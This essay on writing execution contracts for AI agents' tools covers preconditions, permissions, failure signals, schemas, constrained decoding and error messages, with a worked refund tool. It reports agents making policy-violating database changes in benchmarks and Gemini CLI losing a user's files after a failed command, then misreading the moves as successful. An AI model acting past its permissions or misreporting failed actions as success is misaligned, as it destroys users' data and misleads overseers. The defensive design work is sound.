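# Writing the execution contract first: specifying how an AI model acts through tools before building either side

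## What an execution contract declares

An execution contract is a written specification of what an AI model can do through a piece of outside software. It defines the inputs the model may send, the outputs it gets back, the permissions that limit what a request may change, and the signals that show a request has failed. The idea draws on two older lines of work in computer science, one on specifying programs by what must be true before and after they run, and the other on controlling who may read or change stored information. Both apply to language models because a model on its own only produces text. Ordinary software does the work of looking up an order, editing a file or paying out money, so the developers on both sides must agree on what each request means.

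Developers can write the contract first and then build both sides to fit it. If they leave the agreement until later, it tends to be accidental: one person writes the software, another describes it to the model in a paragraph, and the error messages are whatever the code happened to produce. There is some evidence on how much writing the contract first helps and which parts of the contract account for the benefit.

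### The loop between model and runtime

A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can request, such as a database query, a shell command or a refund. The developer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a prose description and a schema. A schema defines the fields, types and allowed values of an input or output in a form that a program can check. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request to run one of these tools with given arguments. A program called the runtime checks the call, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model continues from. The model then produces another call or a final answer. An agent is a model joined to a runtime that keeps this cycle going.

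The formats for calls and results are simple. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a documentation page for developers who build on its Claude models, a call has an id, a tool name and an input object that must fit the tool's schema. The developer's application returns a result, matched to the call by its id, and sets a flag named is_error if the call failed. (The Model Context Protocol, an industry standard, lets tools and models from different makers share such a format.) Anthropic describes each call as a round trip, since the model cannot run the developer's code. Ordinary code therefore always runs between the request and its effect, and it can check the request first.

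### The four parts

Inputs are the easiest part to write down, and a schema covers their form. The contract also needs preconditions, which state what must be true before the tool may run, because a schema cannot cover conditions that depend on the state of the world, such as whether an order exists.

For outputs too, a schema can describe the form but not the meaning. The postcondition states what must be true after the tool has succeeded. It mostly concerns side effects, the changes a tool makes apart from returning a value. A lookup has almost none, but a refund has an important one, and a reply of "OK" is weak evidence that it happened. A verifier, which is a read-only check of whether the postcondition holds, gives better evidence. The contract should also record whether the tool is idempotent, meaning it is safe to repeat because a second identical call has no further effect. Setting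 an order's status to "cancelled" is idempotent, but paying out 50 euros is not unless somebody builds it to be.

A permission is an effect that a given caller is authorised to cause, on given resources, for a given task. The standard guidance comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on guarding stored information against unauthorised use, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Levchenko's computer security lecture slides, *Principles* (2017), reproduce the page with its eight design principles. Under least privilege, every program and user works with the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", which limits the damage that an accident or error can do. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless the designer has listed it as allowed, because a mistake in a list of permissions causes a refusal, which somebody soon notices, whereas a mistake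 in a list of prohibitions allows access, which may go unnoticed for years. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access.

The runtime returns a failure signal when a call did not have the requested effect, or when nobody knows whether it did. The older theory helps less with failure signals than with the other parts of the contract, and its notation shows why.

### Hoare triples and design by contract

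In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P {Q} R: if assertion P is true before program Q starts, assertion R will be true when Q completes. Later writers moved the braces and reassigned the letters. For a tool t, the triple now reads

{P} t {Q}

with P the precondition and Q the postcondition.

Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. If it starts with nonnegative whole numbers and finishes, it gives a quotient q and a remainder r such that x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the program subtracts zero forever, but the triple is still true because it covers only runs that finish. Hoare made this limit explicit with the proviso that the program "successfully terminates". Similarly, neither P nor Q covers a payment call that times out, so a contract for tools needs failure signals in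 addition to the triple.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses such conditions to divide work between programmers. Its example is a courier service in Paris. The client hands over a package of at most 5 kg, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier delivers it within four hours and need not deal with packages that are too big, too heavy or unpaid. In software, the client is the caller and the supplier is the routine it calls. The caller must make the precondition true, and the supplier must then deliver the postcondition. The bug is therefore the caller's if the precondition is false at the moment of the call, and the supplier's if the precondition held but the postcondition fails.

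Meyer concluded from this that a supplier should not test its own precondition. Redundant checks on both sides add code, and more code means more places for things to go wrong, so each condition should be the responsibility of one party. Under his No Hidden Clauses rule, which protects the client, a caller that meets the listed conditions is entitled to the result, and the supplier may not add further demands.

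### When the caller is a model

Meyer's division of labour assumes that someone can fix the caller. A programmer who reads the contract can correct a faulty call once, and the correction holds for every later run. A model writes each call anew, from a context that may include a customer's false statement or an out-of-date file listing, so there is no line of code to correct. *StateMirror* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines a "hallucinated" tool call as one with at least one precondition that is false in the current environment.

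Meyer kept assertions for bugs and wanted programmers to handle special but expected cases with an ordinary conditional. We should expect a model to call tools when their preconditions are false, so the runtime must test the preconditions before each call. Developers can still write the tool in Meyer's demanding style, because its immediate client is now the runtime, which is ordinary code and can guarantee the preconditions.

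Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured what happens when no code checks whether a call is allowed. They used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers and can change a reservations database. Its tools accept well-formed calls even when the airline's policy forbids the change, because the policy is only a document the model is supposed to follow. With gpt-4o-mini, a small, older model, 78% of failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool raised an error. Reddy and colleagues then added four read-only checks that run before the write tools and compare the proposed call with the current database. Success rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 trials, and a second run of 750 trials gave almost the same gain. The newer gpt-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, though they did not replicate that result.

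Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, which blocked 161 calls and was right every time. Another check, on baggage, blocked 42 calls, of which only 2 were real violations. In the retail part of the benchmark, where the tools already test their own preconditions, a second layer of checks didn't help. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference within the noise, and a bug in the added checks explains most of the drop. The retail result illustrates Meyer's point. The runtime should test what no other code tests, and its checks need auditing too.

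The precondition also has to be attached to the tool call. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compares ways to stop a banking agent from changing anything before it has verified the customer's identity. One design divided the conversation into phases and checked for verification when the agent entered the phase for making changes. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, premature changes occurred in 4.4% of tasks, against 4.3% with no safeguard, because the code could assign a conversation to the wrong phase. Task success fell from 46.2% to 20.0%. A later design dropped the phases and put the precondition on the tool calls themselves. None of its 467 changes came before verification, and task success was 49.0%.

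The rule blocks premature changes by construction, so the zero is expected. It is more interesting that the rule did not reduce the number of successful tasks, although this result comes from a single run and the cost per task rose from about 0.9 to 2.2 cents. Models differ a good deal in how much they need the rule. Without a safeguard, Claude Haiku 4.5 made premature changes in 41.7% of tasks.

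*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds Hoare's triple into a runtime. The runtime keeps a table of trusted facts and removes from the model's options any tool whose precondition those facts do not satisfy. After a call, it tests the returned result against the postcondition and discards the result if the test fails. This is enough for a lookup but not for a refund, because discarding the result keeps it out of the table but does not reverse the payment. When a tool has side effects, the postcondition must describe the world outside the runtime, and testing it requires checking the state of that world after the call.

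### Declared to the model, enforced by the runtime

A contract clause can appear in both the text that the model reads and the code that the runtime executes. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades clauses by how strictly they are enforced. A prompt-only constraint asks the model to comply, but no code verifies that it does. A code-checked constraint is tested by the program, which rejects or repairs bad values. A capability-bound constraint, the strongest grade, is one the model cannot break because it lacks the means, for instance because the developer never put the tool on its list.

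Weng and colleagues examined 496 sites in 40 popular open-source agents where a program calls a model and acts on the reply. Of the constraints they found in prompts, 67% appeared only there, including 268 about form, such as the maximum length of a list, that code could have checked. Code ran checks both before and after the call at 82% of the sites, but only 5.3% of the sites enforced everything their job required.

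That last figure depends on a judgement about what each job requires. AI agents drafted the requirements from a description of the job, without access to the code, and human reviewers corrected them. A site fails if it misses a single clause, but the median site met only a third of its clauses, so strict marking alone does not explain the figure. For example, STORM, a research agent, asks a model to answer exactly "Yes." or "No." on whether a topic is acceptable, but then tests only whether the reply starts with "No", so a lowercase "no" approves the topic. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, a policy engine denies a click, but the code that performs clicks never reads the denial.

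The opposite fault is a rule that the runtime enforces but nobody declared to the model, which is a hidden clause in Meyer's sense. The model plans an action, meets a refusal that its context gave no warning of, and may try again. *TraceGrant* (2026) addresses both faults by putting one machine-checkable contract in the agent's context for planning and giving the same contract to the components that enforce it, so the declared and enforced rules cannot diverge.

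### A refund tool in full

For example, a shop's support agent can refund customers. A customer has opened a support case about an 80-euro order, and the shop has already refunded 30 euros of it under an earlier case. The refund tool's contract could read as follows.

```
TOOL  refund

EFFECTS
  Moves money from the shop to the customer's original
  means of payment. Adds one entry to the refund ledger.
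  Changes nothing else.

POSTCONDITION
  refunded = old refunded + amount
  The ledger has exactly one entry for this support case,
  and the entry is for this amount.

PRECONDITIONS
  The customer has paid for the order.
  refunded + amount <= order total

PERMISSIONS
  Caller:    the support agent, while the case is open
  Resource:  the order attached to the case, and no other
  Limit:     one refund per case, of at most 100 euros

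The contract for a refund declares four possible outcomes. `done` means the postcondition holds, and it returns the new refunded total. `refused` means a check failed before the tool ran, so no money moved, and it returns the reason. `failed without effect` means the tool ran and failed, and no money moved. `unknown` means no confirmation arrived and the verifier could not determine what happened.

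INPUT SCHEMA
  amount_cents: whole number, 1 or more. No other fields.
```

The effects come first because they are the reason for everything below them. A tool without side effects would need only a fraction of this contract. In the postcondition, "old" is Meyer's notation for a value at the time of the call. The ledger clause lets the verifier look for the entry at any later time, without a record of the old total.

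The preconditions and the permissions look alike and do different work. A supervisor with no spending limit still could not refund more than the customer paid. Conversely, on an untouched order of 120 euros, a refund of 110 would satisfy every precondition and exceed the agent's permission. The limit has to come from somewhere, too. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses a similar example, in which the agent must keep refunds within an authorised limit on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorisation. If that service is down, the fail-safe default is to refuse. (The checks in the airline experiment worked the other way round, letting the call through whenever a check itself crashed. That is tolerable in a benchmark, less so with money.)

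The schema comes last, and by then it needs only one field. The permissions already tie the tool to the order attached to the case, so the runtime fills in the order number. The model cannot name another order, which makes that clause capability-bound. A developer who started with the schema would probably have included a field for the order number, and would then have needed to check that the model gave the right one.

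Suppose the model requests a refund of 50 euros. The runtime first checks the call against the schema, and it passes because 5000 cents is a whole number above zero. The runtime then looks in the ledger for an entry under this case and finds none. The permissions allow the refund because the case is open and 50 euros is below the limit of 100. The preconditions also hold because the 30 euros already refunded plus these 50 equal the order total of 80. The runtime runs the tool, the verifier finds the new entry, and the model receives "done" with a refunded total of 80.

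If the model now repeats the call, the runtime checks the ledger first, finds an entry for the same case and amount, and returns "done" again, with the total still at 80. Without that early check, it would compute 80 + 50 = 130, find that this exceeds 80, and return "refused" for a refund the customer has already received. The check makes the tool idempotent within a case, but it also means that a customer who is owed a second, separate refund of the same size needs a new case.

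A call for 60 euros fits the schema and is within the agent's permission, but with 30 euros already refunded, it would bring the total to 90, above the limit of 80. The runtime therefore returns "refused" with the reason that 50 euros remain refundable. The tool never runs, the ledger does not change, and the refusal does not use up the case's one refund, so the model can call again with 50. Including the reason helps the model correct its call. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept running into the same rejection and failed all five trials. The runtime should not reduce the 60 to 50 itself, because "done" would then confirm a refund that nobody had requested.

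A colleague in the shop might refund 20 euros by hand between the runtime's check and the payment, so the runtime locks the order from the check until it has an outcome. Meyer described the same problem in parallel programs, where a caller tests that a queue has room, but another caller fills the queue before the first adds its item.

Of the four outcomes, designers are most likely to leave out "unknown". *Soteria* (2026), a system that checks an agent's plans against formal specifications, distinguishes more cases than most. It returns a rejected call to the model with a reason. If a result violates the postcondition, the system halts, since the tool's contract must be unsound. If execution fails, for example because of a network timeout, it returns an error to the model so that the model can try again. That last rule is risky for a refund, because a timeout can also occur after the money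 has been sent, and a retry may then pay twice. The refund contract therefore separates "failed without effect", after which the model may call again, from "unknown", after which the order stays locked and a repeated call runs the verifier instead of the payment. A binary error flag cannot represent this distinction, so the result itself has to include the name of the outcome.

### Testing each side before the other exists

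Once the contract is finished, testing can start before anyone writes the payment code or the model's instructions. A stub tool of a few dozen lines of code replaces the real one. It holds one order in memory and can produce each outcome on demand. A scripted caller replaces the model and sends a fixed list of calls. Each line of the script below starts from the same state, an 80-euro order with 30 euros already refunded.

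| Scripted calls | Expected outcome | Refunded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 50 euros | done | 80 |
| 60 euros | refused, 50 remain | 30 |
| 60 euros, then 50 | refused, then done | 80 |
| 50 euros, then the same call again | done both times | 80 |
| 0 euros | refused by the schema | 30 |
| 50 euros, payment service switched off | failed without effect | 30 |
| 50 euros, reply lost and ledger unreadable | unknown | 30 or 80 |

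The script tests the runtime's checks when it runs against the stub, and the same script tests the real tool once that is ready. Hoare justifies the swap by arguing that it is always valid to replace a subroutine with another that satisfies the same criterion of correctness. Developers can also connect the model to the stub and force outcomes that a real payment service rarely produces during testing. For example, they can see whether the agent assures a customer that the money is on its way after an "unknown" result.

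The scripted caller sends only the calls that somebody thought of, and a model will send others. Neither stand-in can show that the contract itself is right. If the shop deducts a return fee of 5 euros and nobody wrote that into the preconditions, the stub, the script and the finished tool will all have the same wrong amount, 50 euros.

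## Declaring inputs: a controlled test of prose against schemas

The refund tool's input schema has a single field, and a sentence could replace it: "amount_cents is required and must be a whole number of at least 1." A model can read either version, and it isn't obvious that the schema leads to better calls. Everyday experience can't settle this, because developers who write a schema tend to add limits and allowed values that the old description left out. If the calls then improve, the cause may be the added information rather than the format.

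Sigdel and Baral (2026) removed this confound in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*. They wrote one source contract for each tool, with field names, types, required fields, allowed values, numeric limits and examples, and generated every interface from it. One interface was prose, and another was JSON Schema, a standard notation for describing structured data. A third used the same schemas but returned a structured error message after an invalid call, naming the faulty field and what the contract expected there. The tools, tasks and instructions stayed the same.

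### How the calls went wrong

The tasks were small diagnostic jobs. The agent had to find the cause of a fault, or fix it, by searching logs, reading metrics and configuration files, and running tests on a small code repository. Sigdel and Baral sorted its bad calls into three classes:

- Interface misuse is a call that breaks the declared input contract, for example by omitting a required field or naming a service that is not on the list.
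- An execution failure is a call that fits the schema but fails when it runs because a precondition is false. A request to read a file that does not exist is one example.
- Semantic misuse is a call that fits the schema but gets the agent no closer to an answer, such as an irrelevant search or the same search again.

A program can detect interface misuse and execution failures without judgement. To measure semantic misuse, the experimenters listed acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted a valid call as misuse if it fitted none of them. This measure is less reliable because it would count a sensible strategy as misuse if the experimenters had not listed it.

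The model was Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, which is very small by current standards. It attempted 8 tasks with every combination of 4 step budgets (3, 5, 8 and 12), 3 random seeds and 3 interfaces, for a total of 288 runs. Twelve runs timed out, all on the same repository task, leaving 276 to score.

None of the 276 runs solved its task. The main measure was meant to be success under the two tightest budgets, so the experiment cannot show whether schemas help agents finish their work. It does show how the faults shifted.

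| Mean per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with structured errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid calls (interface misuse) | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Sum | 6.86 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Invalid calls fell by 31% with the schema, but semantic misuse more than tripled, so the total barely changed. The total counts a call twice if it was both an execution failure and a semantic misuse, which the definitions allow. Even if that happened every time in the prose runs, their total would be 6.32, still no worse than the schema's.

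The schema turned some malformed calls into valid ones, which then failed about as often as the rest, so the tripling does not mean that schemas made the model choose worse actions. Only valid calls can be judged on whether they make sense. The budgets averaged 7 steps, so if the agent used them up, about 1.6 calls per run were valid with prose, and 1.47 of those went wrong in some other way. With the schema, about 3.3 were valid and 3.03 of those went wrong. Roughly nine in ten valid calls were useless under either interface.

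Structured errors made no difference to the results, to two decimal places. The model made almost four invalid calls per run, so it had plenty of chances to use them. The most likely explanation is that a model this small ignored them. A larger budget didn't help either, and the agent just made more mistakes.

### Constrained decoding

In this experiment, the model saw the schema but could still write a call that broke it, and the runtime rejected the call afterwards. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. A model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one. Constrained decoding steps in between the probabilities and the choice:

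1. Before the model starts, software compiles the schema into a set of rules for tracking a partly written call.
2. At each step, the software looks at the text so far and finds the tokens after which a valid call is still possible.
3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If A is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token t is p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(u), where the sum runs over every token u in A.
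4. The decoder picks a token and the process repeats. The token that ends the output becomes available only when the call is complete.

In the refund tool, once the model has written the field name and the colon, the next token must begin with a digit from 1 to 9, so it can't begin with a quotation mark, a minus sign or a zero. *ChopChop* (2025), a framework for constraints of this kind, gives the general rule that it must always be possible to extend the text so far into one that satisfies the constraint. It calls a constrained decoder sound if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every text that does. Real implementations have had bugs of both kinds, so *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) supplies a computer-checked proof for the core of one such algorithm. The guarantee also fails if a length limit cuts the model off mid-call.

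The formula in step 3 divides the probabilities of all allowed tokens by the same number, so masking does not change the odds between any two of them. Suppose the correct refund is 5000 cents, but the model gives 6 three times the probability of 5 as the first digit. Both digits fit the schema, so 6 is still three times as likely after masking.

Some formatting errors hide a correct answer, and constrained decoding can fix those. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema to 100% for every model, from between 78.6% and 100% without it. Two models had read the prices on a receipt correctly but written them as text instead of numbers, and constrained decoding raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 100%.

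Another task required two calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B made only the search, and constraints didn't change this because the schema accepted a list of one call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls, but the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A schema that required two calls would have forced Qwen to write a second one, but it could not have ensured that the email made sense.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the same split between valid and correct calls on somewhat larger models, using a standard function-calling benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and constraining their output did not change their accuracy of about 55%. For Qwen3-8B, constraints raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Mistral also made valid calls in more than half of the cases where no tool applied.

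In separate tests of JSON answers, Verma found that enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by between 1.2 points (on Qwen3-8B) and 25.3 points (on Llama-3.1-8B). A developer who turns on this constraint should measure accuracy again.

### Whether the pattern holds for stronger models

Stronger models make few errors of form. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 frontier models on 1,000 tasks with 220 real tools, each with a declared input schema. An automated diagnosis of about 6,900 failures attributed 6.9% to malformed parameters, 9.0% to the wrong tool, and 63.3% to "cognitive failures", such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct results. Malformed parameters accounted for a larger share of failures for Claude Opus 4.7, at 11.8%, but it failed only about a fifth of the tasks, so this comes to roughly 25 tasks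 in 1,000.

These remaining errors matter because a valid but wrong call makes a wrong final answer much more likely. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first tool call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. In the runs where the calls then executed cleanly, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

The schema still matters once a model can follow it. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) rewrote one set of tools into as many as 32 schemas that permit the same actions. Some schemas merged many tools into one, some split tools up, and some spread a single action over several calls. They ran eleven models on the same 2,748 tasks. Success ranged from complete failure to 97% depending only on the schema. Even for GPT-6 Luna, a recent closed model from OpenAI, success varied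 by 32 points.

To measure how many failures came only from breaking the schema, Liu and colleagues reran the tasks and accepted any invalid call whose intended action was clearly right. This recovered many of the older models' failures, but almost none for the two Qwen3.5 models, which rarely broke the schema. Their success still fell to between 20% and 25% on a variant that merged the tools and nested their arguments, because they had difficulty working through the interface to the right action.

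On Qwen3-4B, using constrained decoding to force the first call to fit the schema added 29 points for the fully merged tools, made almost no difference for most other variants, and subtracted 11 points when one action took several calls. One variant required the agent to look up each tool's argument names before using it. Adding one sentence to explain this requirement raised success from 7% to 52%, though the sentence supplemented a schema and did not replace it.

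Designing an input contract therefore includes deciding how to divide actions into tools. A developer can test that division with about 100 queries from the real workload, which ranked the schemas almost as well as the full set did. Merging all the tools in a domain lowered scores by a median of 19 points across nine open models, whereas splitting them lowered scores only a little. Splitting has a limit, at least for small models. *TSCG* (2026) reports that the tool-calling accuracy of models with 4 to 14 billion parameters falls to between 0 and 49% once the prompt contains JSON schemas for more than 15 tools.

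The facts in a tool's description also matter, and the most useful ones are often missing. In *DOCSCHISEL*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one kind of information at a time to the documentation of 26 office tools, or removed it. Stating a tool's preconditions raised GPT-4o's success by 0.75 to 11.25 points in each of the three task areas they report in detail. Only 2 of the 14 tool collections they surveyed included preconditions, although 13 gave parameter types. Most other effects were less dependable, and 12 of the 17 kinds of information helped some models and hurt others.

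Outputs should be specified as carefully as inputs. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), agents wrote code that called tools through short function declarations. The information about return values in those declarations changed outcomes by up to 40 points for two of the three agents.

None of these tests repeats the comparison of prose and schema with equal information on a frontier model. They do support Sigdel and Baral's distinction between fitting the contract and choosing the right call. In Sigdel and Baral's results, fewer invalid calls meant more useless ones. It is less clear that this trade-off carries over to models that can do the tasks, since repairing the form of calls raised accuracy somewhat in Chavan's and Verma's tests.

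### Error messages that a model can use

The null result for structured errors does not generalize. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, had models plan moves in 50 small text games, with up to four attempts at each. When one plan tried to open a chest that was already open, the plain error message reported only that the command was not admissible. A fuller message included the bad command, its position and up to 12 commands that would have worked at that point.

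With the plain error, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 of the 50 games. It won 36 with the full error in JSON and 35 with the same facts in ordinary prose, but only 18 when the error left out the list of valid commands. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, winning 8 games with the plain error, 29 with either full version and 9 without the list. In this equal-information test of error messages, the notation made almost no difference, and most of the improvement came from telling the model what it could do instead.

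The two experiments also disagree for a reason other than model size. Opening a chest that is already open is a well-formed command with a false precondition, which Sigdel and Baral would call an execution failure. They used structured messages only for interface misuse. To keep the comparison clean, every interface returned the same fixed message for execution failures, so they never tried structured errors on the kind of fault where Ray and Goyal found the benefit. The runtime can often list the commands that are valid at that moment, which a schema cannot do.

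Such lists do not always help. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, cite work on database queries in which raw errors served about as well as schema-based feedback. They tested 13 open models and found that where an error appears in the conversation can change what the model does next. They also built a layer that repeats the error in a new message with advice on what to do. It raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those of 32 to 70 billion. It produced no measurable gain on a set of tasks that included silently corrupted results.

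A better message also cannot repair a fault outside the caller's control. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested scripted agents, with no language model, on 1,000 tasks with planted faults. A script that repaired arguments from the schema recovered from about half of the timeouts and changed interfaces, while scripts without that repair recovered from none. Overall success stayed at 25%. Every agent scored zero on tasks with authorisation faults and rate limits, because rewriting arguments cannot grant a permission.

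### Changing what the tool asks for

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) changes the tool's inputs, which the work described so far left mostly alone. The paper's system manages work orders for businesses with several brands and stores. Its ordinary interface requires exact identifiers, so a caller opening a ticket must supply the store's id, a string such as 550e8400-e29b-41d4-a716. A schema can check the id's format, but a model can invent an id that passes.

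The new interface, with 85 tools in production, accepts "downtown branch" instead. The tool searches the database for the store. If two stores match, it returns both and prompts the agent to choose one. As with the order number in the refund contract, ordinary code, rather than the model, finds the value.

Pan and Hou ran 50 tasks through both interfaces with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. To make the comparison fair, they gave the old interface full documentation and worked examples of looking up ids. The agent completed 32 tasks (64%) with the old interface and 44 (88%) with the new one. Errors from invented or wrong ids fell from 14 to 2. That drop of 12 equals the increase in completed tasks, but the match does not prove that the descriptive inputs caused the whole gain.

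The experiment can't support that, because it tested several changes together. The new tools also offer a preview of a change and a check of its result. Their replies include a confidence score, the evidence behind the answer and suggested next actions, and their errors list alternatives, as Ray and Goyal's did. Recovery from errors improved too, from 2 of 16 cases to 8 of 11, and the better messages could explain part of that. Running the old interface with only the store search added would have separated the effect of the descriptive inputs from that of the other changes.

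The paper's figures for token use and time conflict. In the head-to-head test, the new interface used 2,520 tokens per task against 1,840, an increase of 680, and took 4.6 seconds against 3.1. A later analysis gives a net saving of 680 tokens and 1.3 seconds per task, reasoning that fewer failed calls mean fewer retries. But the totals measured in the test already include retries, and they were higher with the new interface.

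## A failed command read as success: Gemini CLI, July 2025

A call with correct inputs can still fail, and the agent's next step then depends on what the runtime returns. In July 2025, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, lost a user's files when it continued after a command that had apparently failed. The user, Anuraag Gupta, was trying the agent on a folder of small coding experiments. According to Slashdot, he is a product lead at a cybersecurity firm and not a developer. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and treats Gupta's account as an allegation.

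### What Gupta reported

Programmers discussed Gupta's post on the forum Hacker News, and the site frontpage keeps a copy of the thread, with long quotations from the post. Gupta had asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the files there to "anuraag_xyz project". The agent couldn't rename its own working folder, so it proposed creating a new folder on the desktop and moving everything into it. It ran mkdir, the command that creates a directory (a folder), and then this:

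```
move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

The asterisk means every file in the current folder, and the two dots mean the folder one level up, here the desktop. Gupta looked on the desktop, found no new folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent searched and found nothing. According to the apology it then produced, mkdir had "likely failed silently" and the agent had misread the later moves as successful.

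Gupta's post explains how this could destroy files. The Windows move command does two jobs. If the destination is an existing folder, it puts the file there under its old name. If no such folder exists, it takes the destination as a new name for the file. Suppose the folder held a.txt, b.txt and c.txt, and mkdir had failed. On Gupta's account, Windows then moved the files one by one:

| Step | Contents of the file "anuraag_xyz project" | Files left in the old folder |
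|---|---|---|
| Before the move | no such file yet | a.txt, b.txt, c.txt |
| Move a.txt | those of a.txt | b.txt, c.txt |
| Move b.txt | those of b.txt; a.txt is lost | c.txt |
| Move c.txt | those of c.txt; b.txt is lost too | none |

However many files there are, only the last one survives.

### Whether Windows behaves that way

The move command does rename a file when the target is not an existing directory, according to tldr's *move*, a short reference to the command. The overwriting is more doubtful. Microsoft explains that the command asks by default before it replaces an existing file, unless it runs from a batch script (a file of commands that run unattended) or somebody has turned the prompt off. One Hacker News commenter moved a single file onto an existing one and did get the prompt.

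The asterisk is a bigger problem for Gupta's account. The command's built-in help text, which CodeProject reproduces, describes renaming only when moving a single file. One commenter wrote that moving several files to a folder that doesn't exist stops the command with the error "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another was sure that Windows creates the missing folder and moves the files into it. These accounts contradict each other, but no files are lost in either.

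The database entry describes Gupta's transcript as a conversation in PowerShell, a newer Windows shell with its own version of the command. Microsoft's *Move-Item* covers almost exactly this case. If the destination folder is missing, the first file takes the folder's name, and PowerShell then gives an error that the file already exists. Overwriting requires an explicit option. In the table's example above, PowerShell would stop after moving a.txt, leaving b.txt and c.txt in place.

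The agent probably didn't use PowerShell's version. Gemini CLI Docs' *Shell 工具(run_shell_command)*, a September 2025 Chinese copy of the manual, describes the agent passing Windows commands to the older shell, cmd.exe. Microsoft doesn't specify whether a command passed this way counts as part of a batch script, so it is unclear whether the overwrite question applied.

The chain in the table therefore needs separate moves, one file each, with the overwrite prompt switched off. An agent could easily issue such commands, but the one Gupta quoted is different. The chain would also have left one file on the desktop called "anuraag_xyz project", and a commenter who checked the command output found no such file listed. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) nevertheless reports the overwriting as fact, though it is a guess. Some commenters also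 guessed that the sandbox, which keeps the agent inside its project folder, had interfered with commands aimed at the desktop.

Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows tool and that an AI had helped him write the explanation. The agent's apology adds little evidence, because the model generated it from the conversation after Gupta had reported the folder missing, and the word "likely" marks an inference. The evidence is stronger that the agent issued commands to move files into a folder without checking that the folder existed, and that afterwards neither it nor Gupta could find the files.

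### What a shell declares

A shell is a program that runs text commands, and the contract for an agent's shell tool specifies very little. According to Google's documentation, the tool's only required input is a string containing the command. It returns the command's printed output, the error text, an exit code, and details such as the folder where the command ran. An exit code is a whole number that a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure.

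A copy of the manual that Gemini CLI Docs stored on 3 July 2025 lists the exit code among the tool's results, so the declared output included the failure signal 18 days before Gupta lost his files. If mkdir did fail, the signal could have been lost at any of several points.

The command may never have set the exit code. ReactOS, a free operating system built to work like Windows, once had this fault in its own move command. *base/shell/cmd : move failure does not raise nErrorLevel*, a ReactOS bug report since resolved, describes a failed move that printed an error message but left the code at 0. Because the developers of atloop, another agent runtime, distrust exit codes, their shell tool judges success by the error text instead. This can make successful commands look like failures, since many programs print harmless warnings in the same output.

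The runtime can also lose a command's result before it reaches the model. A commenter in the frontpage thread had seen coding agents that couldn't detect whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received output too truncated to use. If one string contains several commands, the exit code usually describes only the last one.

Finally, the model may receive the exit code and continue anyway. Gupta's post suggested that mkdir's many possible error codes had confused the model. A commenter objected that callers rarely distinguish between these codes and only check for 0. A runtime could make that check in ordinary code, then block every command that changes files until the model has dealt with the failure.

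An exit code also can't show that a command succeeded at the wrong thing. Another commenter moved one file to a nonexistent folder on Linux. The system renamed the file and returned 0, because that is what the command is specified to do when the folder doesn't exist. Each move in the three-file table would succeed in the same way, even though two files disappeared. Under Gupta's reconstruction, only mkdir's exit code could have indicated a problem.

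### Declarations that would have kept the files

If the contract requires the tool to report an exit status and the runtime to act on it, the sequence stops before the first move and all three files stay where they were. This assumes that mkdir failed and returned a nonzero exit status. The requirement that the runtime act on the status matters more than the requirement to report it, because Google had already declared that the tool reports one.

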